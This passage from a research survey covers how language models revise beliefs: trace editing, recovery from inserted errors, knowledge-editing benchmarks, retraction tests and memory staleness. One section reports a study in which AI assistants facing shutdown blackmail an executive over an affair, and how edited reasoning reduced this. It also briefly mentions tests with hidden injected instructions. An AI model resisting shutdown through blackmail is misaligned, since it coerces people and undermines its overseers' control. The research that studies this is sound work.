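The models nearly always recovered. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least. In another test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B answered 99.1% of the problems correctly after five wrong steps, down from 99.8% after one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

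Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. After one false statement about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. In unchanged traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share jumped after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer, so it may help recovery but does not guarantee it.

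Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed hedges and second thoughts from the trace, and the models continued in the same assertive style, with only 7.6% of sentences expressing doubt. Their traces became shorter, and accuracy dropped more consistently than with any other change. A judge model classified 2 to 8% of the paraphrases as altering the reasoning, which is probably too few to explain the whole effect.

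### When recovery undoes a correction

A model's ability to recover from false statements in its trace is useful in mathematics but is a problem when someone revises the trace to correct a fact. A model trained on text that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris may treat the revised sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as an error and undo the correction.

Von Recum and colleagues did not test factual edits, so applying their result to such edits is an inference. Results may be worse for facts, because they are harder to check. A model can check a step in a mathematics problem by working it out again from the question, so rechecking tends to lead back to the right answer. To check where the Eiffel Tower is, it can only compare the new sentence with its memory, which the correction is meant to replace.

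Models may also follow revised facts more readily, because a model that can't derive the answer may just accept what the trace already contains. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a chat model leaves "The answer is 3" uncorrected when the sentence is in its own reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", but corrects it when the user writes it. If the same holds for factual claims, a model would accept a correction in the trace more readily than one in the prompt. However, reasoning models check their own text much more, and von Recum and colleagues observed models recovering from text in their own traces.

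The direct evidence on facts is also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, and these models mostly kept to their first claim. But models in Ren and colleagues' experiments often reasoned their way back to outdated knowledge. A sentence inserted at inference time lacks the supporting story that the false documents provided.

If assertive traces make a model doubt less, as the paraphrasing result suggests, then an editor that writes plain, confident traces should make the model less likely to reject a correction. EditCoT's editor may already do this, since it rewrites the trace as a short series of statements. But the model would also be less likely to detect when the editor has inserted a wrong fact. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off.

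### Hand-written and resampled steps

Macar and colleagues argue that many edits to traces have little effect because the model would never have written the new text. They call such edits off-policy and count EditCoT among the earlier work that makes them. An on-policy edit uses text that the model could plausibly have produced at that point in the trace.

They tested the difference in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that a company executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models often threatened to expose the affair. To discourage this, the researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were written by hand ("But wait, is this really the right approach?") or taken from another model or another trace by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model write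 many continuations from the same point, kept those whose next sentence had the intended meaning, and let the model continue from there.

Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail, and the direction of the change varied. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The two kinds differed less in their effect on the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of hand-written sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). A hand-written sentence could therefore briefly redirect the reasoning without changing the outcome.

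Part of the advantage of resampled sentences may come from their content. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan the model has just described, while the hand-written ones would fit almost anywhere. In mathematics problems the pattern partly reversed, and the model ignored 9.2% of hand-written sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The same might be true of factual corrections, since "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" means the same thing anywhere in a trace.

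Resampling is poorly suited to correcting firm beliefs because it can only select text that the model sometimes writes. If a model places the tower in Rome in one continuation out of 1,000, the software needs about 1,000 attempts to find one, and for many recent facts it would never find any. Resampling is more useful where a model already produces the old claim in some continuations and the new one in others.

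### Deleted steps that come back

Deleting the old belief from a trace has its own difficulty, because the model may write it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure how persistent a sentence is with the following procedure:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, delete the new one as well and continue from there.
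4. Stop when nothing similar appears. The number of rounds the content survived is its resilience.

This also gives a better estimate of what a sentence does. If the deleted content returns, the answer may stay the same even though the content was essential. The researchers therefore compare the answers of ordinary traces with those of traces from which the content is entirely absent, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

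importance = Σ p′(a) ln[p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p is the distribution of answers with the sentence in place, and p′ is the distribution without its content. Suppose a model answers "France" 90% of the time and "Italy" 10% of the time when its trace contains "The tower is in Paris", but gives each answer 50% of the time when no such sentence appears anywhere. The importance of the sentence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the two distributions were the same, the importance would be zero.

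In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" contributed almost nothing to the decision, although they sound like reasons for it. They disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had much more effect.

For a correction, the method would separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the model keeps writing "Paris" after each deletion, so its belief is entrenched and appears in the trace. In the second, the model stops writing "Paris" but still answers "France", so it is using a belief that is not in the trace, and editing the trace will not remove it. AGM contraction also requires that the model's remaining beliefs no longer imply the claim, which neither test measures.

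### Instructions placed in the trace

Hand-written text can change behaviour under other conditions. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserts instructions at the start of the trace, worded as the model's own thoughts. If the user asks for an itinerary without commas, for example, the trace begins "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

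On IFEval, a test of whether models obey such constraints, this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In another test, the data the model has to process contains a hidden, irrelevant instruction. R1-Qwen-32B ignored that instruction 34.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, and 66.4% with the reminder in both the prompt and the trace. On a test with harmful requests, beginning the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals by about 40 percentage points in models that originally refused fewer than 20%.

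The researchers link these gains to attention. While writing a trace, the models attended mostly to the trace and little to the prompt. This fits the idea that the same correction has more influence in the trace than in the prompt, although an attention map does not prove what caused the answer.

The contrast with the hand-written sentences in *Thought Branches* has at least two likely causes. One is position, since Thinking Intervention also worked less well in the middle or at the end of a trace, and von Recum and colleagues found that early changes affected the final answer most. The other is clarity, since "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" is a direct instruction that, in that test, repeats the user's request, whereas "But I'm not sure" doesn't point to any particular action or conclusion. If so, a correction should work best as a direct statement near the start of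 the trace.

An instruction about commas doesn't contradict a model's beliefs about the world, as a new fact might, so the model is less likely to resist it. The method also requires write access to the trace, which most companies with closed models don't give outsiders, partly because it would help people bypass safety measures.

### Traces that reject the edit

Huang and colleagues tested factual edits in models that reason about images. One edit identified a photograph of the Central Library of the National Autonomous University of Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. In one trace, the model recognised the library, noted the conflict with the edit, and answered according to the photograph.

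Teacher forcing hides such failures because the model never writes a trace. Huang and colleagues instead measure grounded success, which requires that the answer match the edit and that a second model confirm that the trace bases the answer on the edited fact. On the reasoning model Vision-R1, accuracy under teacher forcing exceeded grounded success by 5.5 to 99 percentage points. On an ordinary model, LLaVA-1.5, the gap was always below 23 points.

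The next table gives results for Vision-R1. Valid format is the percentage of outputs with the markers that separate the trace from the answer. The other columns give grounded success with a new photograph of the same subject, first when the photograph is compatible with the edit and then when it contradicts the edit.

| Method | Valid format | Compatible image | Conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|
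| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 68.7 | 22.4 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 0.0 | 73.4 | 43.2 |
| WISE (separate copy of some weights) | 0.0 | 35.8 | 7.2 |
| GRACE (lookup table of edits) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveEdit (small added modules) | 53.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| In-context edit | 85.5 | 57.2 | 10.8 |

Three failures account for these numbers:

- **Broken format:** Weight changes destroyed the expected structure of the output. This did not always destroy the content. After fine-tuning, no output had the right format, but only 27.5% were repetitive or garbled.
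- **Rejection:** With the in-context edit, the format mostly survived but the model sided with the image. LLaVA-1.5, which writes no trace, accepted 92.3% of conflicting in-context edits, compared with 10.8% for Vision-R1.
- **Failure on new wordings:** On the model Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE had 91.2% grounded success on the original question but 0.2% when the researchers reworded it. It recognises only inputs that closely match the stored one.

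A model may be rational to reject an edit that contradicts a photograph, because the photograph is evidence against the edit. Non-prioritized revision would allow this refusal. The result is therefore weaker evidence about corrections such as the pope's name, where only the model's memory conflicts with the new fact. Grounded success may also understate how well weight edits work, because a model that has fully absorbed a fact might use it to answer without citing it in the trace.

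### Training the model to accept edits

CRANE, the method Huang and colleagues propose, retrieves the relevant edit and trains Qwen2.5-VL to use it. They first fine-tuned the model on 6,000 example traces, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, correct format and a suitable way of reasoning. When the image and the edit conflict, the model gets the full reasoning reward only if its trace contains a word such as "however" and refers to the edit. When the edit concerns something else, the model gets a reward for ignoring it.

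With conflicting images, grounded success rose from 6.1% for an in-context edit on the untrained model to 96.9% after training. Almost all of this gain came from training on the example traces, which reached 96.9% without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mainly helped with irrelevant edits. The share of answers about other images that these edits left unaffected rose from 50.1% to 68.1%, so nearly a third were still contaminated. The training also helped on a different benchmark of news and Wikipedia images, where the trained model scored 87.0% and the untrained one 67.8% when both received the correct fact.

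CRANE learns to decide whether an edit applies to the image and, if it does, to follow it. It does not learn to judge how credible the edit is, so it would follow a false edit as readily as a correct one. The reward and the test both check whether the trace cites the edit, so the test may overstate how well the trained model performs.

On multi-hop questions with conflicting images, CRANE used the edited fact as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time, but only 40.8% of its final answers were correct. A correct answer also requires the model to have learned the next fact and to combine the two, so Success improved far more than Closure did.

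### Reasoning that strengthens the first belief

A model can also return to an old belief gradually, by finding more and more reasons for it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this tendency using a property of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and is about to read a report that will move her to either 0.9 or 0.3. She must consider the two outcomes equally likely, so that the average is still 0.6. If she expected the report to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already. In symbols, with b for the prior belief and Δb for the change,

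E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

Knowing the prior should therefore not help anyone predict the direction of the change. To test this, the researchers collect many questions and fit the line Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε, where ε is the error. The Martingale Score M is the estimated slope:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(bᵢ − mean of b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean of b)²

A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise, or low ones to fall, relative to the rest. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, which differs from epistemic entrenchment in AGM theory. Take four questions:

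| Belief before reasoning | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The mean prior is 0.5 and the mean change is zero. The numerator is 0.015 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.015 = 0.034, and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M = 0.17. The reasoning moved each belief further in the direction it already leaned.

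He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions to accept or reject academic papers. GPT-4o read each reasoning step and estimated the belief it expressed. With chain-of-thought reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These values are per step, so the effect can build up over a long trace. With a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, M averaged 0.072 across all experiments, barely below the 0.075 with no prompt.

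In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. This counts against one harmless explanation for a positive slope, that the model starts out too cautious and becomes more confident as it works through the question, because that would make its forecasts more accurate. Random error in the measured priors is unlikely to explain a positive slope, since it would push the slope down.

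None of this involves corrected facts, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. But if entrenchment extends to facts, a model that begins its draft with "Paris" would build support for Paris before a correction to "Rome" appears. Beginning the trace with "Rome" would lead it to build support for the correction instead. That favours inserting the correction before the model commits to an answer.

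### Correct answers after invalid traces

Suppose a corrected model writes that the tower is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy, and then answers "Italy". The trace may not show what the model believes or how it reached the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested part of the assumption that it does in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step.

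Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. The program checks that the arithmetic is right and that each step uses the quantities it should. A trace can use the wrong quantity and still end in the right answer if, for example, both quantities equal 21.

The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) on valid traces only, for problems that take up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

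They also trained models on damaged traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

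The models with scrambled traces did as well as those with valid ones, although none of the traces they wrote passed the check. This shows that a trace can help a model without being a valid argument, but its content may still matter, since most of each trace was still readable. In the models trained on traces from other problems, the trace more clearly contributed nothing to the answer. These models answered most short problems correctly while writing about something else, and did slightly worse than models that wrote no trace.

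Puduppully and colleagues point out that their models are small and that they measured whether traces were valid, not whether the traces caused the answers. Their results still suggest that a right answer from a corrected model does not show that the reasoning before it is sound, and that a trace which looks sound on familiar questions may become unreliable on harder ones. Traces may be least trustworthy for long chains of consequences, where an evaluator most needs them.

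A claim's presence in a trace is only weak evidence that the model relies on it. An evaluator can get better evidence by changing the claim. Suppose a trace places a tower in Rome and the model answers that the tower is in Italy. Replacing "Rome" with "Madrid" should change the answer to Spain. If the answer is still Italy, it did not depend on that claim in the trace.

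## Withdrawing beliefs and revising them more than once

The corrections discussed so far replace one claim with another. Sometimes we learn only that a reason was bad, as when a newspaper retracts a report. The appropriate change is then contraction, which means removing a claim without adding its negation. This is a harder test of a model because the model isn't given a new answer and has to work out what the remaining evidence supports, which may well be the same conclusion as before.

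Suppose a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in France only because a guidebook places it in Paris and a ministry lists it among French monuments. If the guidebook turns out to be unreliable, the model should keep this belief, because the list still supports it. If the list is unreliable too, the model should leave the question open. A model that drops every conclusion whose support someone questions will get the first case wrong, and one that never drops a conclusion will get the second wrong.

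ROME and its successors are poorly suited to withdrawing a belief, because they need a new answer to write into the weights. They can replace "Paris" with "Rome", but they can't leave the city unspecified. The experiments below put the evidence in the prompt instead.

### A program that records its reasons

Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, described a program that handles withdrawal by recording the reasons for each belief. Each belief is a node with a list of justifications. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. A belief that is out lacks a valid reason but is not necessarily false, so a claim and its negation can both be out.

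A typical justification requires some nodes to be in and others to be out. If it requires nothing, it is always valid, and the node it supports is a premise. The program can make assumptions by requiring a node to be out. For example, "nobody has moved the tower" can be in as long as "someone has moved the tower" is out.

Take these nodes:

- G: The guidebook is reliable (premise).
- L: The ministry's list is reliable (premise).
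- F: Paris is in France (premise).
- P: The tower is in Paris (because of G).
- C: The tower is in France (because of P and F together, or because of L alone).
- S: People near the tower speak French (because of C).

| Step | G | L | P | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in | in | in | in | in |
| Withdraw G | out | in | out | in | in |
| Withdraw L as well | out | out | out | out | out |
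| Restore G | in | out | in | in | in |

Withdrawing the guidebook removes the belief about Paris but not the one about France, which the list still supports. Restoring the guidebook brings back every belief that depended on it, because the program has kept the justifications.

The program also rules out circular support. If someone adds S as a further reason for C, then C and S would still support each other after both sources have gone. Neither would trace back to a premise, so the program withdraws both beliefs. A language model risks the same circularity whenever its earlier answer is still in the conversation, because it may treat that answer as evidence.

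When two beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's program traces their reasons back to the assumptions involved and gives up one of those assumptions. Suppose P now rests on the premise that builders put up the tower in Paris (E) and the assumption that nobody has moved it (N). Someone then adds the premise that the tower is in Rome. The program retracts only assumptions, not premises, so it keeps E, gives up N and concludes that someone has moved the tower. The AGM postulates leave open whether E or N should go.

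A language model keeps no such record. Its trace may contain reasons, but nothing marks which later sentences depend on which earlier ones.

### Priorities and scores

Park, Lim and Choi tested how well models manage without one in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026). They gave ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters some evidence and a question. After the model had answered, they sent a message that withdrew part of the evidence and repeated the question. The original evidence and the model's first answer stayed in the conversation. If E₀ is the original evidence, R the withdrawn part and q the question, the right second answer is

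y₁ = f(Cl(E₀ \ R), q)

Here E₀ \ R is the evidence left after the withdrawal, Cl gives everything that follows from that evidence, and f picks out the answer to q.

In the simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. It must choose the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B starts with priority, and the second message withdraws it.

| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Answer before | Answer after |
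|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | 7 | 9 | 5 | B | B |
| Answer should change | 9 | 7 | 5 | B | A |

Including both cases prevents a model from succeeding by always repeating its answer or always changing it.

Park and colleagues adapted three further tasks from existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. In one ProofWriter-style example, the premises are that Anne is blue, that she is kind, that blue people are quiet, and that kind people are quiet. If someone withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind.

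The table gives average accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, the models wrote a short reasoning trace before their second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with trace | Should change, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
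| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models were correct about twice as often when the answer should change as when it should stay. A short trace narrowed that gap by more than half. The high score for changed answers on FOLIO is weak evidence of good reasoning, because the correct answer in those cases is always "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on those cases and 0% on the cases where the answer should stay.

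The cases where the answer should stay the same also test two abilities together. On the priority task, B loses one reason and keeps another. In bAbI and FOLIO, the withdrawn item may have had nothing to do with the answer. An example in the FOLIO format withdraws "Anna is a teacher" from an argument that Milo the cat is an animal. A model that drops the conclusion there fails at locality, because the conclusion's original support is untouched.

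The averages hide large differences between models. Without a trace, OLMo-3-7B kept the right answer on the priority task in 0.2% of cases, Qwen3-14B in 17.1% and Qwen3-32B in 97.8%. Adding a trace raised Qwen3-14B's score to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B's only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Even Qwen3-32B scored only 48.8% on the corresponding ProofWriter cases with a trace. Current commercial models are much stronger than any of the ten tested and would probably score higher.

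In the traces for one case, candidate S had both priority and the highest score, 837. After S's priority was withdrawn, Gemma 3 12B and 27B stated the rule about scores correctly but chose X, whose score was 774, because they had also removed S from the contest. The wording may have contributed, since a candidate can also withdraw from a contest, but that would not explain the errors on ProofWriter. There, Qwen3-32B wrote that a statement could no longer be derived but answered "false" instead of "unknown", treating the lack of support for the statement as a reason to reject it.

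### Instructions and training

Telling the models to reconsider helped little. Park and colleagues added an instruction between the withdrawal and the repeated question, such as one to keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. In answers given without a reasoning trace, these instructions raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points across five models and the four tasks when the answer should have stayed the same. General advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4 points, so directing the models to the remaining evidence added less than two points.

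Fine-tuning on the right answers after a withdrawal had a much larger effect. When models were trained and tested on the same task, accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Little of this gain carried over to other tasks. Training on the priority task added 44.5 points on that task, but only 6.0 on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 16.4% to 5.6%. The training examples contained answers without reasoning, so the models may have learned task-specific patterns instead of a general way to reassess evidence.

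### From added premises to repeated revision

Earlier benchmarks did not include cases where a conclusion still holds after a premise is withdrawn. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced Belief-R, which adds premises but never withdraws them. In one example, a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. The benchmark then adds a third premise, either that she will study late if the library stays open or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. The library staying open looks like a further requirement, so the expected answer changes to say that she may or may not study late. Having textbooks to read is just another reason to study, so the original conclusion stands.

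Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and found that they generally struggled. Models that were better at updating were often worse at keeping conclusions they should have kept. Belief-R's expected answers follow common sense more than AGM theory. Neither version of the third premise contradicts the others, so if the rule about essays has no exceptions, Vacuity requires the believer to keep the conclusion in both cases. Belief-R instead treats the rule as a default, much like one of Doyle's assumptions.

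*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) tests models on logical questions over several turns of conversation, adding and withdrawing premises. According to Park and colleagues, it withdraws premises only where the answer should change, so a model could pass those cases without checking whether another reason for the original answer remained.

*AGM-Bench* also tests repeated revision. Its 2,400 synthetic scenarios are based on six postulates for single revisions and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for successive ones. Seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. In the benchmark, Inclusion means minimal change and Preservation means the stability of unrelated beliefs. In AGM theory, Inclusion holds automatically when a new claim contradicts an old one, so the Inclusion violations must come either from cases without a contradiction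 or from a stricter reading of the postulate.

Over several revisions, the models kept information retracted in an earlier step and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than standard chat models on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. He and colleagues found that reasoning tends to strengthen a model's starting belief, which might explain why models keep retracted claims, but not why they lose unrelated ones.

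Other forms of correction also work less well when repeated, probably for different reasons. Many successive weight edits damage the model itself, while with EditCoT there are more stored edits that can be mistaken for one another.

### A retraction added to the old text

In Park and colleagues' tests, a new message withdrew evidence that remained in the conversation. In regeneration, software instead deletes the withdrawn claim and every step that depended on it, and the model writes those steps again. A model that fails when the evidence remains might succeed after regeneration, because it no longer has to ignore the withdrawn evidence.

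Park and colleagues blocked the last token of the input from drawing directly on the evidence or on the model's first answer. The text stayed in the conversation, however, and other tokens could pass on its content, so this was not deletion.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) measures how much influence text retains after it is corrected. The experiment used 200 short passages such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, so the word appeared in both versions. In eight of nine models, the old value gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats on the new value compared with the control, which multiplies its odds against the new value by about 1.8 to 10. The new value can still be more likely, so the shift does not always produce a wrong answer.

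The old value persists because a later correction cannot change the internal states of earlier tokens. Ding blocked different connections and found that the old value mostly reached the answer in one of two ways. In three models, including the 32- and 70-billion-parameter ones, it came at least partly directly from the original sentence. In the other six, it came through the text after that sentence, including the correction. Software that deletes a sentence would therefore also have to make the model reprocess everything after it.

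Ding concludes that appending a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) compares an appended correction with a fully corrected text, using Llama 3.1 8B and passages about invented people and projects. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one, so the corrected text scores 100% by construction.

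Given the outdated text and one correction, the model used the correction on about a third of two-hop questions. With 512 revisions, that share fell below a tenth. Padding of the same length that revised nothing lowered the share much less, so the content of the revisions matters more than their length.

The wording of the correction also mattered. The model used the correction on over 90% of the questions when it named the question it answered, but on only 10% when it was just a labelled value. The model accepted false corrections that named the question almost as readily, so better wording makes a model more likely to accept a correction but no better at judging whether it is true.

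### Deleting the affected steps and writing them again

Regeneration requires a way to delete steps, a record of which steps depend on which, and a model that can fill the gap using the remaining steps. Researchers have studied these parts separately.

A model can be trained to delete steps from its own reasoning while it writes. In *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the model assigns each step to one of a fixed number of slots, and reusing a slot deletes the step it held. The training is meant to improve efficiency, so the model learns to drop steps it no longer needs rather than steps that rest on a withdrawn claim.

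Tracking dependencies is straightforward once someone has recorded them. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) gives a method for doing this in conversations. When someone withdraws a premise, the method removes exactly the arguments with a recorded link to it, directly or through other arguments. The proof does not cover links missing from the record. The method would also remove a conclusion that has a second, independent reason, unless the record treats that reason as a separate argument.

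A language model can write the record itself, with mixed results. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of which journals had since retracted. For each item a, the model listed sets of source statements, S₁ to Sₘ, each of which it considered sufficient on its own. If D is the set of deleted statements, the record predicts that

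a survives if and only if Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for some i

An item stays if at least one of its reasons is untouched, as in Doyle's program. To check the records, Choudhary removed the deleted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The conclusion counted as surviving if at least four of the five answers matched, and as lost if at most one did.

After the retracted abstracts were removed, the records agreed with this check in 68% of cases where the model had merged two names for the same thing, but in only 33% of cases where it had written a summary. All the incorrect summary records kept content that should have been removed. The model had stored one list of reasons for a whole summary, so a source that supported one sentence could keep all the other sentences in the record. When the model listed reasons for each sentence, agreement rose to 100%. This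 suggests that a reasoning trace should record the reasons for each step rather than for the conclusion as a whole.

Choudhary's results also show why deleting only the withdrawn claim is not enough. Removing just the facts taken directly from the retracted abstracts reduced the share of test searches that returned invalid content from 32.2% to 28.0%, because most of the invalid content was in conclusions built on those facts.

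Regenerating the missing parts introduces random variation. The model built two graphs from the same 300 abstracts, and they differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted abstracts changed only 6,248. So if a regenerated trace ends in a different answer, the cause may be random variation rather than the withdrawal. Traces are much shorter than these graphs and may vary less.

No published experiment appears to have combined these parts on a reasoning trace and compared the result with an appended retraction. Park and colleagues' tasks would allow this comparison. In the priority task, deleting the sentence about B's priority would leave an ordinary question about who has the highest score. Facts that the model also holds in its weights would be harder to withdraw this way. If someone deletes "the tower is in Paris" from a trace, the model may write it again, as Macar and colleagues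 observed with other deleted sentences.

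## Which questions a correction reaches and how long it lasts

Editing the Eiffel Tower's location in a model's weights changes that copy of the model for everyone who uses it. EditCoT instead keeps the correction in an outside memory, which changes only the answers that pass through it, so anyone who runs the same model without the memory still gets "Paris".

| Correction | Where it sits | Which questions it can reach | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
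|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit or document finetuning | The model's weights | All of them, though some draw on weights that still hold the old fact | As long as people use that copy | Reload the old weights or edit again |
| In-context edit | The prompt | Those in the same conversation | One conversation | Leave it out of the next prompt |
| Trace revision | An outside memory, copied into the trace | Those where the model writes the relevant step and the search finds the correction | One answer, though the memory keeps the entry | Delete the entry |

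Trace revision needs a memory, a search program and a written trace. If any of them is missing, the model uses its old belief, which the revision left unchanged.

A wrong correction is easier to undo in the outside memory than in the weights. Deleting the entry restores the model's original answers, as DP2 requires when someone learns "Rome" and then "Paris". *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight edits are difficult to undo without the original weights. A developer who kept those weights can reload them, but loses every other correction made since.

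### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how the weak points of trace revision combine. Let r be the probability that the search finds the right correction for a step, c the probability that the model then uses it (its compliance), and h the probability that the model gets an ordinary step right. If these events are independent, a question with n hops, m of them edited, succeeds with probability

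P = (rc)ᵐ hⁿ⁻ᵐ

This illustration uses invented values of r = 0.95, c = 0.9 and h = 0.9. A three-hop question with one edited hop succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9², or about 69%. With two edited hops, the probability is about 66%. The table shows what would happen if a developer could make one part perfect.

| Change | One edited hop | Two edited hops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 65.8% |
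| Perfect retrieval | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Perfect compliance | 77.0% | 81.2% |
| Perfect ordinary hops | 85.5% | 73.1% |

With one edited hop, improving the model's reasoning about ordinary facts helps most, because two of the three steps depend on it. Compliance matters most when there are two edited hops. Retrieval matters least here only because it starts out higher.

The independence assumption is doubtful. A model that rejects one correction may also reject the next, and if the two edited hops always succeeded or failed together, the 66% would rise to 77%. The formula also assumes that the model writes down every step, and it leaves out irrelevant corrections that get inserted into ordinary steps. Both make its estimate too high.

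*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) measured how much imperfect retrieval lowers RippleCOT's accuracy, using Qwen3-32B and a filtered set of MQuAKE's invented edits. RippleCOT answered 83.2% of multi-hop questions correctly with its own retrieval and 91.0% when given exactly the right facts. Rewording the questions lowered the first score to 77.2% but the second only to 90.6%, so the new wording apparently impaired retrieval and not reasoning.

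### Memories that later facts make invalid

An outside memory also goes out of date. Suppose it records that the tower is in Rome, and a year later someone adds that the tower is in Milan. A search for the tower's location matches both sentences about equally well.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the memory held every version of a fact, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of the test questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version stayed beside it in the prompt, and one of the two models that read the results answered less accurately than it did without the sorting.

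Overwriting the old version avoids this, provided the software recognizes that two sentences are about the same fact. Matching the subject's full name put the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. A looser matching program raised it to 71.4%. The Levi identity assumes the believer knows which old belief the new one contradicts, but in a memory of plain sentences, finding that belief is a large part of the task.

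Updating is harder still when the new sentence doesn't mention the old fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which something a user tells an assistant invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it outright. In some, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop assuming that they cycle.

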